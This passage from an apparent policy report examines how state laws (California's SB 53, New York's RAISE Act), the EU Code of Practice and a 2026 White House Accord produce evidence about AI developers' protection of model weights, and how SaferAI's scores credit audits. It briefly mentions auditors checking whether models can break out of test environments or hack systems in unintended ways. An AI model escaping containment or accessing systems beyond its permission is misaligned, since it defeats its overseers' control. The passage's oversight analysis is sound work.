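*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law, which trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to check. The report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. For weight security, that choice may decide whether the law produces any useful evidence. A single sentence about "appropriate" standards, like the one in xAI's framework, gives a grader nothing to assess.

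California's incident-reporting rules have a larger gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A thief could therefore copy and sell the weights without causing a reportable incident. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so the public will get only anonymised annual summaries. Ziosi says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and theft without injury seems a clear example of one.

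New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's model. It also requires a published framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to the state. Illinois has a similar law.

The European Union's Code of Practice has a more useful security requirement than either state law. Under Commitment 6, signatories define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then put in place measures that meet it. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

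Most frameworks lack a stated goal, which would let a grader see whether a developer had excluded insiders or foreign states from the threats it plans for. But signatories to the Code give the full framework only to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may cut whatever would weaken their security, so the summary might leave out the goal. The Code is stricter about theft than California is, since signatories must report a serious breach, including the copying of weights out of the company, to the AI Office within five days. The Code is voluntary, so it doesn't cover every developer, and Meta declined to sign when it appeared in 2025.

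### The auditors in the White House Accord

Outside auditors will soon work inside several developers, though their job may not include weight security. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's first deadlines, which the White House published in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

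The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. The controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. "Cybersecurity" here means the harm a model could do to other people's systems. The accord's list of controls doesn't mention the theft of model weights.

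The White House's December wording is no broader. It describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. An auditor who checks whether a model can break out of its test environment will probably look at how well the company isolates its networks, which also matters for preventing theft. A company could ask its auditor to examine access to the weights as well, but the accord doesn't require it.

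The accord's four layers of controls don't require publication of the auditors' findings either. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the administration's task force also told developers in October to report incidents. A report to the government doesn't necessarily reach a grader, though.

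| Source of evidence | What the public gets | What may stay private |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, with explanations of any cuts | Individual incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | A framework | Individual incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the framework, where needed | The full framework, including the security goal, and reports of theft |
| White House Accord | A timetable for controls | The auditor's findings |

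Microsoft and Amazon, the two companies with SaferAI's highest marks for containment measures, did not sign the accord, so even full published reports on weight security from every auditor would not help anyone check those two marks.

### What one verdict would do to a score

SaferAI's method can give credit for audits. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, a developer's score for containment measures is normally a weighted average of two criteria: how precisely the framework defines the measures (60%) and proof that they are sufficient (40%). Anthropic scored 50% and 25% on these, for a weighted average of 40%. A third criterion is the strength of the process by which third parties verify the measures. If a developer's score on this criterion is higher than the weighted average, it replaces the average.

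Suppose a developer's framework committed it to a yearly outside audit against SL3, with a published verdict, and SaferAI scored this commitment 75% for verification. Containment measures make up about 4.4% of the total score, so the effect would be as follows.

| Developer | Containment mark now | With the audit | Gain in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 75% | Less than 0.1 points |
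| Microsoft | 49% | 75% | 1.1 points |
| Anthropic | 40% | 75% | 1.5 points |
| OpenAI | 40% | 75% | 1.5 points |
| xAI | 0% | 75% | 3.3 points |

The audit would nearly double Anthropic's or OpenAI's security subscore. It would also put xAI, which has described no specific controls, above Amazon, which has published three pages on its security. That seems right, because a competent outsider's examination of the defences is better evidence than any description of them. But a developer that wants a better total could find easier ways to get 1.5 points than opening its systems to an auditor every year.

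SaferAI reads only frameworks, so a developer that published an excellent audit result would gain nothing until it wrote the audits into its framework. The criterion also concerns the process of verification, so a developer that failed a rigorous audit could score as well as one that passed. SaferAI could fix both problems by recording the date and result of the latest audit beside the score for what the framework promises.

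The Future of Life Institute could collect the essential facts by adding four questions to its questionnaire: which attackers the developer aims to stop, who last checked whether it could stop them, what that check did not cover, and what it found. The questionnaire for the July 2026 edition had 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. The rest came under external safety testing, internal deployments, and safety practices, frameworks and teams, with no separate heading for information security.
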